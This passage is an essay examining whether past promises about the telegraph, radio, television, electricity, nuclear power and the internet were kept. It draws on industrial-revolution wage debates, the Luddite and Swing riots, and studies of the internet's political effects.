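# Public scepticism toward new technology and whether past promises of broad benefit were kept

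## What was promised, and how can a promise be checked?

Public scepticism toward new technology is doubt that a technology will bring the benefits claimed for it. It differs from distrust, which is the expectation that those who control a technology will not act in your interest. A person can believe that a search engine works very well and still distrust the company behind it. Since the 1850s, inventors, company heads and politicians have told the public that the telegraph, radio, television and the internet would strengthen democracy, prevent war or make ordinary people better off. Technology companies now make much the same claims about artificial intelligence. Whether people have good reason to doubt these claims depends a good deal on whether the earlier promises were kept, and judging that requires knowing what the speakers actually said.

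### Peace by wire, lessons by television

In August 1858 the Atlantic Telegraph Company finished laying a cable between Britain and North America, and Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged greetings over it. Buchanan hoped that the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" and would spread religion, liberty and law. He also asked all nations to treat it as neutral "even in the midst of hostilities", which suggests he did not expect it to prevent every war. His reply was more a courtesy than a forecast, but it was excellent publicity for the company, whose directors obtained permission to publish both messages. The Spectator printed them that month. The line worked for three weeks. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1858* (2024), one of the Queen's messages had taken more than 16 hours to arrive, and E. O. W. Whitehouse, who had directed the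 work, wrecked the cable by raising the voltage to speed up transmission. Lasting service began in July 1866.

Radio revived the same hope in a stronger form. In *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912), an interview in a popular American magazine, Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of wireless telegraphy, said that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. Marconi was competing with the cable companies, and in the same interview he offered to send a word across the Atlantic for two or three cents when they charged twenty-five. Later promises also came from people with a commercial interest. As the communication scholar Vincent Mosco (2002) points out in *From Here to Banality*, the president of General Electric spoke of radio as a means to "general and perpetual peace on earth" when his firm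 owned the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). People with no obvious stake, including the Episcopal bishop of Washington, said similar things.

Education was the favourite promise made for television. In 1928 Lee de Forest, who invented a vacuum tube essential to broadcasting, imagined a weekly half-hour stroll through a famous art gallery and a weekly talk on safe driving by a police officer. The Film Daily (1939) reported that David Sarnoff, the head of RCA, opened the company's building at the New York World's Fair by saying that television would shine "like a torch of hope in a troubled world" and create a new industry with work for many. According to Time's *Communications*, RCA invested $50 million in television over twenty years, so Sarnoff had a strong reason to hope it would succeed. The government later took up the teaching role. In *President Johnson asks Congress to aid public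 television, 1967*, Johnson (1967) reminded Congress that the federal regulator had reserved 242 channels for noncommercial stations in 1951, and asked for money to help run them. His request, sixteen years later, means he probably did not think the market had provided educational television by itself.

### The internet's promises

Gore (1994), in *Remarks prepared for delivery by U.S. Vice President Al Gore*, made the fullest promise at a United Nations telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that officials from more than 100 nations were due to attend. Gore asked them to help build a "Global Information Infrastructure", a worldwide network of networks, and foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy" in the forums it would create. He said the network would also bring economic growth, better health care and a cleaner environment. In return, he urged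 governments to let private investors into their telephone systems, allow competition, regulate flexibly, keep networks open to all information providers and guarantee service to everyone. American firms stood to gain from markets that opened on those terms, although Gore presented the reforms as good for the countries that made them.

John Perry Barlow was a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group. On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that, as Barlow described it, threatened fines of $250,000 for indecent language online. Writing from Davos, Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told the "Governments of the Industrial World" that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. He promised a world that anyone could enter and where anyone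 could speak without fear. He wrote that China, Germany, Singapore, the United States and others were putting up "guard posts", which might work "for a small time" and then fail. Barlow stood to gain support for his cause, and his covering email told readers they could leave his name off.

Four years later President Clinton, whose signature had provoked Barlow, made much the same forecast about China. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), he wished the Chinese government good luck with its crackdown on the internet, which he said was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". The audience of scholars, students and officials laughed, but Clinton was really addressing Congress, to which he had just sent a bill giving China permanent normal trade relations. Opponents of the bill objected that China abused human rights, and he answered them partly by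 predicting that liberty would "spread by cell phone and cable modem". Clinton hedged more than people now remember. He granted that membership of the World Trade Organization would not create a free society overnight and did not guarantee political reform.

In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to prospective shareholders, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that the company existed to make the world "more open and connected". He said its tools could bring "more accountability for officials" and that governments would in time respond more directly to their people. He also expected a stronger economy with better products, and insisted that Facebook made money to build better services, not the other way round. The letter was part of the *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), which Facebook filed with the SEC, the American securities regulator, to register up to $5 billion of stock.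 In the same filing, Facebook warned buyers that Zuckerberg would control a majority of the votes. In a later version, it reported that advertising made up 85% of its 2011 revenue.

Gore and Clinton in their speeches, and Zuckerberg in his letter, made the democratic promise while asking their audiences to open a market, pass a bill or buy shares. These requests explain why all three dwelt on the benefits and left the conditions in subordinate clauses. The requests do not make the promises false, and Clinton may well have believed everything he said.

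### Mosco's myths

Mosco thinks the repetition is no accident. For him a myth is more than a false statement; it is a story that lifts people out of ordinary life and helps them cope with its contradictions. He argues that in the myths of "cyberspace", history, geography and politics were all coming to an end, and that people had already heard most of this about the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television. Around 1970 cable television enthusiasts were calling for an "electronic highway system", and according to Mosco one Washington think tank presented cable as a cure for urban riots. Each wave fades as the technology turns from a marvel into a utility. Then the next one starts, helped by what Mosco calls "historical amnesia", in which the new enthusiasts do not mention the earlier ones.

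The pattern is real, but the forgetting looks more selective than Mosco allows. Gore opened his speech in Buenos Aires with a passage that Nathaniel Hawthorne wrote in 1851, inspired by the telegraph, about the globe as one vast brain. Zuckerberg named the printing press and television as his models. Both men remembered the earlier technologies but not the disappointment that followed. Mosco's examples also come from a search for grand claims, so they cannot show how often promises fail. Some of the promises he cites came true, such as early promoters' claims that the telephone would let people shop from a distance and keep families safer.

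### Two families of promise

Most of what these speakers promised about public life and prosperity concerns either democracy or living standards. The democratic promises cover information, participation, accountable government and the fall of censorship. The living-standard promises cover output, pay, prices and free services. Living standards here means what people can consume and how well they live, including their health and leisure. The table pairs a speaker's version of each promise with a finding that would count against it.

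| Family | Promise | A speaker's version | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Information | Gore: a "Global Digital Library" for every school and library | People with access know no more about public affairs than similar people without it |
| Democratic | Participation | Gore: citizens take a much larger part in decisions | Voting and organising stay flat, or fall, where access arrives |
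| Democratic | Accountable government | Zuckerberg: officials answer more directly to the people | Corrupt or failing officials keep office as easily as before |
| Democratic | Fall of censorship | Barlow: guard posts on the network soon fail | Governments that set out to censor succeed for decades |
| Living standards | Output | Gore: "hundreds of billions of dollars" more world growth | Output per hour grows no faster than it would have done |
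| Living standards | Pay | Gore: "well-paying jobs" for educated workers | Typical wages stand still while the work changes |
| Living standards | Prices | Narodny's interview with Marconi: messages at about a tenth of the cable price | Users pay as much as before for the same service |
| Living standards | Free services | Narodny's interview with Marconi: some wireless power "free of any charge" | Users would give the service up for next to nothing |

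The promise of peace fits neither family. Marconi's claim that wireless would make war impossible was proved false by two world wars. The weaker claim, that there have been fewer wars than there would have been without the telegraph or radio, is much harder to refute or support. The same difficulty applies to every row of the table.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Gore told the conference that people who blamed bad telephones on poverty had it "exactly backwards", and that bad telephones caused the poverty. He noted that the 24 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had 16% of the world's population and 70% of its main telephone lines. We would expect the same pattern whether bad telephones caused poverty or rich countries simply bought more telephones. To tell which is true,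 we would have to observe the same country over the same years with and without the telephones, which is impossible.

Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an accident of timing or geography that separates cause from correlation. For example, the Atlantic cable resumed service on 28 July 1866, a date that depended on engineers and weather, not the cotton market. To see how faster news affected trade, researchers could compare the gap between cotton prices in Liverpool and New York in the weeks before and after that date. But if something else had affected the cotton trade that summer, they could wrongly attribute its effect to the cable.

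A test also needs a time limit. Gore gave one when he said that he and Clinton wanted the American network to reach every classroom, library, hospital and clinic by the end of the century, which anyone could check in January 2000. Zuckerberg expected governments to become more responsive "over time", which sets no date by which the promise could be said to have failed. The tester then has to choose a date, and the choice can change the verdict. Mosco was writing in December 2002, after the dot-com crash, when the American telecommunications industry had shed 500,000 jobs and few respectable businesses besides eBay and, to a lesser degree, Amazon made money from the web. The economic promises looked much worse then than they would nine years later, when Facebook alone earned a profit of $1 billion. An early verdict can also be too kind. *The New Republic*, an American magazine, had credited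 radio with dispensing with "political middlemen", but in 1927 it complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing".

Checking a promise also means asking who gains. Suppose nine workers earn $30,000 each and a tenth earns $100,000, for an average of $37,000. If a new technology doubles the tenth worker's pay and leaves the others' unchanged, the average rises 27%, to $47,000. That fulfils a promise of growth but not a promise of better lives for everyone. An overall measure can hide political differences too, since the same network can help dissidents reach more people and help the police watch them.

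Pay and output don't capture consumer surplus, the value a user gets from a good beyond the price paid for it. Marconi's prices provide an example. Suppose two merchants each want to send one word across the ocean, and the first would pay up to 40 cents and the second up to 10. At the cable price of 25 cents, only the first sends the word, and the surplus is 15 cents. At 3 cents both send, with surpluses of 37 and 7 cents. Total surplus rises from 15 cents to 44, while total spending falls from 25 cents to 6. Anyone who looked only at the industry's revenue would conclude that the telegraph business had collapsed. When the price falls to zero, as it has for many online services, there is no revenue from users to measure.

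### How a verdict can mislead

A promise can be tested only if it makes a definite claim, and many of these promises are vague. If Clinton's joke meant that China could not control the internet, a single case of successful censorship would refute it. If it meant only that control would be costly and incomplete, almost no evidence could refute it. Since defenders will choose the weak reading and critics the strong one, a reasonable rule is to test what the audience would have understood, given what the speaker was asking for. Clinton was asking Congress to set aside its worries about repression, and incomplete censorship would not have been much of a reason to do so. His stated hedges still count in his favour, and they rule out any reading in which he promised quick reform.

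People also remember failed predictions more readily because they are more fun to quote. They still repeat the old line that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", but rarely repeat forecasts that were dull and correct. The editor who republished Marconi's interview online notes that virtually all of its technical and political predictions were wrong. Yet Marconi also said that sending a word across the Atlantic would one day cost a few cents, and today it costs far less, even if wireless telegraphy is only partly responsible. The amnesia Mosco describes would have the opposite effect. If the public forgets each round of broken promises, the record since 1858 cannot explain why people are doubtful now, and their doubts must come from something more immediate.

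People also stop noticing benefits once everyone has them. Mosco cites interviews with early American telephone users. Those who had seen the first telephones in the 1890s still spoke of them with something like awe, while people born only a few years later said things like "Telephones were no big deal". In the 1940s a Tennessee farmer who could remember life without electricity told his church that the greatest thing on earth was the love of God and the next greatest was electricity in the home. Mosco argues that electricity had its greatest material effect after it had become too ordinary to notice, and a survey that asks people what technology has done for them will tend to miss those effects. People can stop noticing harms too. In 1946 de Forest berated American broadcasters for cutting radio time into commercial "spots (more rightly stains)", but most later listeners took the spots for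 a normal part of radio.

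## Did earlier machines raise living standards, and for whom?

Britain is the natural place to begin testing the promises about output and pay, because it industrialised first and economic historians have reconstructed its wages and prices back to well before the factories. Its workers eventually became much better off. But for about sixty years their pay seems to have lagged behind what they produced, though historians still dispute by how much, and some of the people whose work the machines took over never got back what they lost.

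### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, thought Engels had described his own time rather well and named the period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

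If the average worker produced 100 in 1780 and received 60 of it in wages, roughly the share Allen estimates for the late eighteenth century, then by 1840 the average worker produced 146 and received 67. Wages rose by 7, while the income of everyone else, mainly landlords and business owners, rose by 39, from 40 to 79. By 1900 the average worker produced 277 and received 150. Wages were then two and a half times their 1780 level, and labour's share of output, which had fallen from 60% to 46% by 1840, had recovered to 54%. Almost all of the wage growth came after 1840, too late for people who started work in 1780.

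Allen blames a shortage of capital for the pause in wage growth. The new technology required factories, machines and cities, and the people who could finance them earned high returns. The profit rate roughly doubled, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 capital had caught up with the technology, after which wages rose along with output. Population growth made the shortage worse, since every extra worker needed equipment. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared.

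Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) corrects Allen's figures of 46% growth in output and 12% in real wages. Allen's method should have given 39% for output. The 12% comes from an older wage series by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18%. These corrections narrow the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

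Crafts also rejected the conclusion that the rich gained at workers' expense. The example above treats wages and output as if they were measured in the same goods, but workers bought mostly food, while the goods that machines made cheap, above all cotton cloth, were largely exported. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, wages rose by 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker, so employers were paying out about the same share of output as before. Profits' share rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the share going to landlords as rent fell by almost as much, so in Crafts's view income moved from the old rich to the new. This answers Engels well on how income was divided, but workers' living standards depended on how their wages compared with the price of bread.

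### Which wages?

These calculations all depend on a wage series, and historians have several. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, built the most pessimistic one. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, followed building workers' wages over eight centuries in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) and found no trend before 1800. He has argued that workers gained more than capitalists from the changes that followed.

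Feinstein and Clark differ mainly over prices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he thought were the better components of their price indices and ended up much closer to Feinstein. Allen was hardly neutral, but he also found a pause, though a shallower one, in Clark's own series. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. They concluded that day wages understate incomes during the industrial revolution. If people earned more partly by working more days, some of the gain was payment for lost leisure.

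| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Against output per worker, up about 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | Far behind |
| Allen | 18% | Less than half as much |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Almost level |
| Clark | 46.5% | Ahead |

How soon and how fully workers shared in the growth depends on which wage series is used. By Clark's figures, the average worker shared fully, so it would be wrong to cite the industrial revolution as a warning about machines. Feinstein's figures imply that workers waited two generations while the gains went to other people. The evidence leans toward Feinstein and Allen, since Crafts, who disagrees with Allen about much else, also saw no good reason to prefer the higher wage series. The dispute is narrower than the table suggests, because even Clark's data show little increase before the 1810s, and nearly everyone agrees that real wages grew steadily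 from the later 1830s.

A slow rise in real wages may also have been a better result than it looks. Population growth sped up from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the next half-century. Crafts calculated that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820 if they had responded to population as they did before 1770. Instead they rose by about 12%. If that is right, industrialization left British workers better off than they would otherwise have been, though few could have noticed any improvement at the time. Nobody can check whether wages would have kept responding to population in the same way.

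### Weavers, Luddites and Captain Swing

The averages hide the cotton hand-loom weavers, whom machines first made prosperous and then ruined. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, power-assisted machines had cut this to 300. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and many displaced spinners took up the loom at home. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cite the belief that weavers in these years earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

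After the power loom arrived, hand-loom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, which according to Crafts was its 1770 level. Cotton workers in factories earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Yet the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 between those years. Some of them disliked the idea of factory discipline, but Lancashire also had few other jobs, and the weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Its witnesses wanted help from Parliament and had reason to exaggerate, but the wage records show a similar fall. By 1850 only 43,000 hand-loom weavers remained.

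The collapse may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the day. In 1819 he told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting this view.

The Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, and people now use their name for anyone who is afraid of technology. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, the machines were stocking frames of a type more than two hundred years old. The knitters who worked them objected to some employers, who used the frames to make shoddy stockings cut from wide cloth, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and paid less than the agreed rate or paid in goods. A declaration of January 1812, issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", threatened the frames of employers who did these things, and raiders often spared other employers' frames.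 In the same year a committee of knitters asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill.

Machine-breakers outside Nottinghamshire came closer to the modern meaning of "Luddite". The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth, wanted to stop the gig mills and shearing frames that replaced them, and cited a sixteenth-century statute against gig mills. Lancashire crowds attacked power-loom factories in a year of very high food prices. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this sort of protest "collective bargaining by riot", which fits Nottinghamshire very well. Workers who could not legally form a union had few other ways to bargain.

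The larger outbreak came in the countryside. Threshing, or beating grain from the husk, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830, labourers acting in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing" smashed machines, burned farm property and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The courts passed 252 death sentences.

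To find out how much threshing machines contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official farm surveys, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. That difference could arise without machines causing riots, for instance if both were common in large farming parishes. It could also understate the effect if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble.

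Caprettini and Voth used soil type as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how restive their labourers were. They also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before then. Caprettini and Voth estimated that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, whereas the simple correlation gave less than 0.4.

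The large estimate should be read with caution, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher had advertised one. If newspapers advertised about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate is the combined effect of nine machines, and each caused about 0.7 riots. That is still a big effect for one machine. The method also assumes that clay soil affected riots only through threshing machines, and wheat parishes may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure.

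Machines were not the only cause of the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the unrest to the way a wildfire starts, and the harvest before the riots was poor. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, but they make sense, since a labourer who could walk to a job in a mill town had less reason to riot.

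### Electricity, first in factories and then on farms

Factory owners already knew a good deal about machines when electric power arrived, but they took about forty years to get much out of it. The economist Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when people were asking why computers had not shown up in the productivity figures. Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

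David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory, where one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Buildings had several floors to keep the machines near the engine. The first owners to go electric mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when every machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build on one floor with lighter roofs, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one without stopping the others. But that required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap one that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind.

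Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Someone judging the electric motor in 1900 would have called it a disappointment. But promoters can use this example to excuse any invention that has not delivered yet. A better reason for patience would be evidence that the few firms already reorganised around the new technology are doing better than the rest.

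In 1935 about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines past a few farmhouses to the mile, and often asked farmers to pay $2,000 or more per mile. In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for building rural lines. It expected to deal largely with the utilities, but they showed little interest in its terms, so it lent mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. With simpler poles and standard designs, the cooperatives built lines for under $1,000 a mile. Some utilities then rushed to build what farmers called "spite lines" along the most profitable roads to spoil the cooperatives' territory.

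The economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback studied the first years of the Rural Electrification Administration and found that the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years. Comparing changes in the same counties over time, they found that the agency's loans raised crop output and limited the fall in land values, with much smaller effects outside farming. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power. These figures leave out the work farm women saved by no longer carrying water by hand, which may have been the greatest benefit. Utilities had been extending their lines slowly before 1935 and might have reached most farms eventually, but the cooperatives reached them sooner with cheap loans from taxpayers.

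### Too cheap to meter

Nuclear power was supposed to make electricity cheap, and for almost everyone that promise failed. On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers in New York that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He did not promise free power. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build and very little to fuel, and if nearly all the cost is fixed, a power company might as well charge every home a flat monthly fee instead of reading meters.

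Strauss's son later said that his father had been thinking of fusion, on which the commission was running a secret programme, and not of the fission reactors then being designed. Even if that is true, the audience could not have understood him that way, since they did not know about the programme. A better defence is that Strauss spoke of the next generation and named no date. His own commission had told Congress earlier that year only that nuclear power might in time cost about as much as power from ordinary plants, and few people in the industry seem to have taken Strauss's remark seriously.

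Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but reactors were expensive to build. The Congressional Budget Office found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, even before interest. Suppose a company expects to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor for $2 billion and pays 8% of that each year to its lenders and shareholders. Running 90% of the time, the plant produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so construction adds about 2 cents to the cost of each one. If the reactor costs $6 billion instead, construction adds about 6 cents, regardless of the price of uranium. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and Georgia's electricity customers are paying for much of the difference.

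Other countries did better. South Korea's construction costs fell as it repeated similar designs, and France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades. Nuclear plants also burn no coal and cost little to run once construction is paid for. They provided useful power, which is a respectable record for a technology, but its ordinary or high price fell short of the promise.

### Bargaining power or patience?

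In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson present a general theory of who gains from machines. They argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's wages. According to Seabright's (2024) review, they think what matters is the social and institutional context in which people adopt a technology.

The theory distinguishes average productivity, which is output per worker, from marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Suppose ten hand-loom weavers make ten pieces of cloth each. An eleventh would add about ten more, so employers compete for weavers. If an employer then installs power looms that two people can mind, and those two turn out 200 pieces, output per worker rises from 10 to 100. But a third minder would add almost nothing, and eight weavers need other work. Because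 employers pay for what one more worker would add, wages can fall even as average productivity rises sharply. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can still help workers if the industry grows enough to hire more people for its remaining tasks, or if other industries grow and hire, as weaving did when machines took over spinning. Automation helps more reliably when inventions also create new tasks for people, as the railways did.

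Workers must also be able to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and the law had long barred workers from bargaining together, while factory owners quietly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared gains from about 1850 and credit the new tasks that became common then, along with the later extension of the vote and the growth of trade unions. They argue that neither the machines nor the harsh factories were inevitable, because people choose which technologies to develop and how to run a workplace.

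The usual reply is that the gains spread without anyone steering them, through cheaper goods and growing demand for labour. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, was not persuaded that innovation needs steering away from automation. *Power and Progress*, a harsher review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused the book of using economic history uncritically and of treating surveillance as peculiar to early factories when every organisation watches its members.

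The British dates support the reply, at least on how the pause ended. Allen's figures have real wages growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860. Most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871, so neither the vote nor legally secure unions can have started the rise. Growing investment could have, and so could new tasks. The new tasks appeared earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson's date suggests, since the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose, according to Crafts, from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Unions may well have helped later, when wages grew faster than output (1.61% a year against 1.03% between 1860 and 1900), but cheap American grain was also lowering the price of bread then.

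The argument that machines helped workers by making goods cheaper fits America in the 1920s better than industrializing Britain. In Britain, clothing was a small part of a poor family's spending, and foreign customers got much of the benefit of cheap cotton. In America, unions were losing members and factory output per hour was growing much faster than pay, yet workers could buy what the factories made. Ford cut the price of its Model T from about $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s.

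The reply is weak because it promises gains only "in the end". A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was 59 in 1840, and by then the trade was dying. Higher demand for labour mostly benefited other people, often younger ones. The Swing riots support both sides. Other jobs did reduce the harm, which fits the reply, but only for labourers who lived within reach of them.

Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about choice is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people in Britain had chosen different machines in 1810. There is some support for the part about working conditions. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, over the protests of owners who predicted ruin, and the cotton industry kept growing. The larger claim is that inventors could have made weaving more productive without making weavers redundant. The best evidence for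 it is the mechanisation of spinning, the one earlier case in which cotton machinery raised the demand for labour, though nobody had planned that effect.

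## Did internet access make politics more democratic?

Lancashire's hand-loom weavers had no vote, and in the worst years of their decline the law barred them from bargaining together. Gore, Barlow, Clinton and Zuckerberg promised that the internet would directly help people like them by giving them information, a voice and a way to organise. Researchers have tested this promise by studying how politics changed in places where companies built cables and phone masts. The effects depended a good deal on who controlled the news beforehand.

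### Liberation technology and its critics

Optimists took the phrase "liberation technology" from a 2010 essay of that title by the political scientist Larry Diamond. In Diamond's account, citizens with phones and an internet connection can publish news that the state press leaves out, record officials' misconduct, monitor elections and organise protests. Organising protests this way matters most in a dictatorship, where unhappy people often don't know how many others are unhappy too. Suppose each of a thousand townspeople would join a march if at least 300 others were going. If they can't find out how many are going, everyone stays at home. If 301 of them can see one another's promises to go, they all go, and the other 699 have reason to follow.

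Diamond hedged this claim. China, Belarus and Iran had already learned to filter the internet and to find and punish dissenters, and Diamond expected political organisation, more than the technology, to decide who won. The essay came out a few months before the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in December 2010. Phone videos spread, and the Arab Spring began. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) mentions another Tunisian vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, who had set himself on fire a few months before Bouazizi. Presumably nobody filmed it, and no uprising followed. The two men lived in different towns, so the comparison is only suggestive.

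In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov disputed the claim that internet access makes politics more democratic. He argued that the internet helps dissidents but also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. Secret police who once had to follow an activist around town can read the activist's list of contacts instead. He also doubted that most people would use the internet for politics when it offered so much entertainment.

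The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who spent time with protesters in Turkey and Egypt, argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online tools let a movement fill a square before it has built any organisation. Older movements needed months of meetings to gather a crowd, and those meetings gave them leaders who could negotiate and members who could change tactics together. A movement that skips this work may not know what to do next, and the government can wait it out. Tufekci later added that social media companies profit from outrage, which helps populists reach voters.

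### What 496 studies found

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles and groups their results under ten political variables. Participation mostly rose with the use of digital media, and political knowledge and the variety of news people saw tended to rise too, though less consistently. Trust in institutions mostly fell, while hate, polarisation, populism and exposure to misinformation mostly rose. People's online contacts tended to be like-minded. Findings on political expression were mixed, because some people speak up online and others go quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular.

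Only 24 of the articles could support a claim about causes. Most of the rest reported correlations, many of them from surveys. If people who have lost faith in their government go online to find others who feel the same, a survey will show the same link between internet use and distrust as if the internet had caused the distrust. The 24 causal articles mostly agreed with the others about the direction of effects, which is reassuring. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues could only count how many effects went in each direction, because the studies measured things too different for the sizes of the effects to be averaged.

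The gains clustered in autocracies and emerging democracies in South America, Africa and Asia, and the harms in Europe and the United States. The simplest explanation is that the internet adds more where people had fewer sources of information before. Someone whose only television channel belongs to the president gains more from a connection than a Dane with a choice of independent newspapers. The pattern may also reflect how the research was done. Researchers mostly studied voting in established democracies and protest elsewhere, and they have done few studies under authoritarian governments, so some harms there may have gone unrecorded.

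Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues scored a fall in trust as harmful in a democracy, but in their summary of causal studies from autocracies they left readers to decide whether it was harmful. Oswald (2023), in *Public Discourse in Online Environments*, writes that losing trust in an autocratic regime might be a necessary first step towards democracy. Part of the difference between regions may therefore come from the scoring. Oswald also distinguishes internet access from social media use. Internet access was mostly associated with more political knowledge, while the results for social media were mixed, probably because it distracts people and lets them assume that important news will find them.

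The evidence for the gains is weaker than the counts suggest. For trust, knowledge, participation, news exposure and expression, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial links and 33 harmful ones, while studies that shared their data reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful. The reviewers suspect that surveys about participation, which seldom publish their data, explain the difference.

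Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, repeated the review with studies published up to March 2024, adding 110 papers. They found a few minor coding errors and reached the same conclusions. Most of the studies are correlational, however, so repeating the review does not establish causation. Oswald was still asking "What causes what?" when the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the result in *The evidence is piling up*.

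### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The largest study of cause and effect, by Guriev and colleagues, examined third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch video on a phone. In 2007 there were about 4 mobile broadband subscriptions for every 100 people in the world, and by 2018 there were 70. The researchers matched maps of 3G coverage, drawn to the square kilometre, with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Interviewers asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government.

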